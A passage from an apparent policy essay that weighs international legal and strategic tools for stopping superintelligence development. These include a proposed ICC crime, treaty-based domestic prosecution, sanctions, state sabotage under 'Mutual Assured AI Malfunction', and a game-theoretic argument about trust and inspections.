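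McKinnon also concedes that the new crime might weaken an already fragile body of law, and that rich and powerful people might try hard to hide their work, which would increase the danger. This is a serious concern for superintelligence, because investigators may have little time to find a hidden project. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, McKinnon says that international criminal law "notoriously lacks teeth". She thinks its real value is in expressing shared ideals, and points out that the idea of genocide has entered our moral consciousness even though most architects of genocide never face trial in The Hague. The idea of postericide might similarly make some researchers ashamed to work on superintelligence, but it would have less influence on those who are proud of the work.

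### Whom the court could try

About 125 countries belong to the International Criminal Court (ICC), including Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but the United States, China and Russia do not. The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but announced in 2002 that it wouldn't ratify it, Russia withdrew its signature in 2016, and China never signed. The court can normally try only crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens, which rules out trying an American for work done in California or a Chinese official for acts in Beijing.

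The UN Security Council can refer crimes in any country to the court, as it did for Sudan's Darfur region in 2005 and Libya in 2011. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral, and Russia and China vetoed one for Syria in 2014. A referral doesn't guarantee an arrest, because the court has no police. Its judges issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, but he stayed in power for another ten years.

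Making it a crime under the Rome Statute to build superintelligence would require an amendment. The members would have to adopt it unanimously or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and it would bind only those that accepted it. The court couldn't try the new crime if it was committed by a citizen of a member that hadn't accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. When the members added new war crimes in 2010, they agreed to give non-members the same protection. On those terms, and without a referral from the UN Security Council, the court could try someone for building a superintelligence only if both that person's country and the country where the work took place had accepted the amendment. An American working in London would be exempt even if Britain had accepted it.

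The members are now struggling to protect the powers the court already has. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges, and on 9 October 2026 it imposed full sanctions on the court itself. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, describes the court as in "survival mode". The members had already moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague. The International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) attributes the move to concerns about who could attend, since some court officials were under American sanctions and some delegates faced visa restrictions.

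In the International Criminal Court's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, the members' representatives call for the sanctions to be lifted immediately. But Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) points to growing signs that members are preparing to change the Rome Statute to meet President Trump's demands. Governments considering such concessions are unlikely to give the court new power over American AI companies. The sanctions could also make it harder for the court to use American software and cloud services, which it might need to examine an AI system.

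The members are slow to add crimes even without a dispute of this kind. In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed an amendment to criminalize ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. It would cover unlawful or wanton acts by people who know the acts are substantially likely to cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term. The members didn't adopt the proposal at either of their next two annual meetings. Maddrick, who advises Vanuatu's mission to the United Nations and works for the campaign group Stop Ecocide International, argues for the new crime in *No Climate Justice Without Enforceable Law* (2024).

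The members of the International Criminal Court took even longer to introduce the crime of aggression, which means waging an illegal war. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, named the crime in 1998, but the members agreed on a definition only in 2010, and the court gained the power to try it in 2018. If AI developers reach superintelligence within a few years, a new crime that takes twenty years to introduce will come too late.

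The proposed wording on ecocide could still help someone drafting a law on AI. Prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for the damage to occur, and a "substantial likelihood" is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. However, an act is "wanton" under the proposal only if the expected damage is clearly excessive compared with the expected benefits. An AI company would argue that new medicines and faster economic growth justified a small risk, and judges would have to estimate that risk.

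Hamilton (2025), in *Criminalizing Ecocide*, expects the main and perhaps only benefit of prosecutions to be a chance to recognise in law that humans are inseparable from nature. McKinnon similarly holds that international crimes matter most for the values they express.

### Evidence that the court deters

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons tested whether the court prevents crimes. They used counts of the civilians deliberately killed by governments and rebel groups between 1989 and 2011 in countries with a history of civil war. They examined whether the number killed fell after a country joined the court and as the court became more active, adjusting for other likely causes of violence.

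Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of a trial from what they call social deterrence, the fear of losing support at home or abroad. They found that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining the International Criminal Court and when it was pursuing more cases. The effect on rebel groups was less consistent and depended on whether a group sought legitimacy.

These results suggest that even a weak court can save many lives. But a government that already intends to restrain its army has less to fear from joining, so the results may partly reflect which governments joined rather than the court's influence. Jo and Simmons tried to account for this, but no statistical adjustment can rule it out completely.

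The findings are less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence, which has to prevent every violation. The countries most likely to build a superintelligence haven't joined the court, and they depend little on foreign aid or approval. A government that expects superintelligence to give it decisive military power may not care whether others consider it legitimate.

### A duty to prosecute at home

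Countries can instead promise to make something a crime under their own laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty bans the state from doing. The member must pass criminal laws to enforce this and apply them to its own citizens wherever they are. It must also help other members with their investigations. The United States, China and Russia belong to the convention, along with about 190 other countries. Its members already have the police and prisons that the ICC lacks.

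Passing such laws early also lets the police act before an attack. Japan had no law specifically against making the nerve agent sarin when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Japanese parliament passed such a law the following month. The convention came into force in 1997.

Article VII doesn't require a country to hand over suspects. For nuclear crimes, the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism of 2005 requires a member to either extradite a suspect found on its territory or pass the case to its own prosecutors. The United States, China and Russia have joined this treaty as well. A treaty on superintelligence could combine both duties.

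| Developer | British draft | ICC, if members add the crime on the terms of 2010 | Treaty combining both duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| British engineer in London | Covered | Covered if Britain accepts the amendment | Covered if Britain joins |
| American engineer in London | Covered | Not covered | Covered if Britain joins |
| British engineer in Dubai | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if Britain joins; the Emirates must extradite or prosecute if it joins too |
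| American executive in California | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the United States joins; otherwise at risk only when visiting a member |
| Chinese official in Beijing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if China joins, but China would have to prosecute its own official |

The combined treaty works best against private developers, provided the major powers join and enforce it. Dozens of members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack complete laws to carry it out, decades after it came into force. A single country without such a law would matter more under a ban on superintelligence, because developers could move there. A country might even try to attract them, as some attract companies with low taxes.

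The treaty would do little about a government that breaks the ban itself. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but used sarin on its own people in 2017, and Bashar al-Assad's government would not prosecute its own commanders. French judges issued a warrant for Assad over earlier chemical attacks, but in July 2025 France's highest court cancelled it because serving heads of state are immune from prosecution in foreign courts. The judges could pursue Assad again only because rebels had overthrown him, whereas a ruler who controlled a superintelligence might never lose power.

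### Sanctions and sabotage against states

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, a government that recklessly built a superintelligence would be breaking international law even without a new treaty.

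That duty is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can judge only states that have accepted its authority, and it depends on the Security Council to enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

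Other countries could punish the offender with economic sanctions. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues studied about 200 uses of sanctions and judged roughly a third to be at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such counts may underestimate the value of threats, because they leave out countries that give up a weapons programme to avoid sanctions. He finds that the threat works best on countries that depend heavily on the United States. China doesn't depend on it in the same way, and nobody could easily put comparable pressure on the United States itself.

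Sanctions also work slowly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to strict limits in 2015. North Korea has been under sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has kept its weapons. If a state could get from automated AI research to superintelligence in a year or two, sanctions might barely have begun to hurt its economy.

Sabotage could work faster. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally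 bomb them. Knowing this, each state would have less reason to try. MIRI's protective actions would involve similar attacks, but under the rules of a treaty.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Sabotage works differently, because a superintelligence might leave a rival unable to retaliate. The rival therefore has to discover the project and stop it while intervention is still possible. It must also decide, possibly with poor information, when ordinary AI development has become a bid for dominance.

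The threat must also outweigh a very large prize. Suppose a government expects a superintelligence to be worth $10 trillion and a project to cost $500 billion. If sabotage would stop nine attempts out of ten, the expected gain is still $1 trillion, twice the cost. Sabotage would have to stop more than 95 percent of attempts to make the project unprofitable, unless the government also feared a war. Fear of war might deter the government from starting, but it might also deter a rival from attacking a nuclear power's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by making clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, and by building large data centres away from cities.

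### Whether shared fear is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that once political leaders recognise the dangers of racing to build superintelligence, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". The usual argument for racing is that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reason that, if so, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Losing control of such a powerful system would also endanger the country that built it. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

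Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if

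10*p* > 1 + *p*

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to obey.

The conclusion depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would not race. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice however trustworthy the other country was. President Trump, who treats superintelligence as a race to win, seems to put the reward nearer 12. Katzke and Futerman would answer that he underestimates the danger to the winner, but the prospect of a shared disaster deters only leaders who believe it could happen.

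Another of their examples shows how inspections could change a government's decision. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

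Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to need very large data centres and to look different from civilian AI development. They acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Such a project also looks harder to distinguish from civilian work in 2026, when OpenAI's commercial models can already hack simulated networks and do some of the company's research. A government could let a company develop a superintelligence as its next product, and inspectors might see nothing unusual until late in the work.

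Their argument is also about states, which they assume are well informed and care most about survival. A company's founders may care more about money or fame, and may think the danger is small. Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, each would need laws and inspectors to control developers within its borders.
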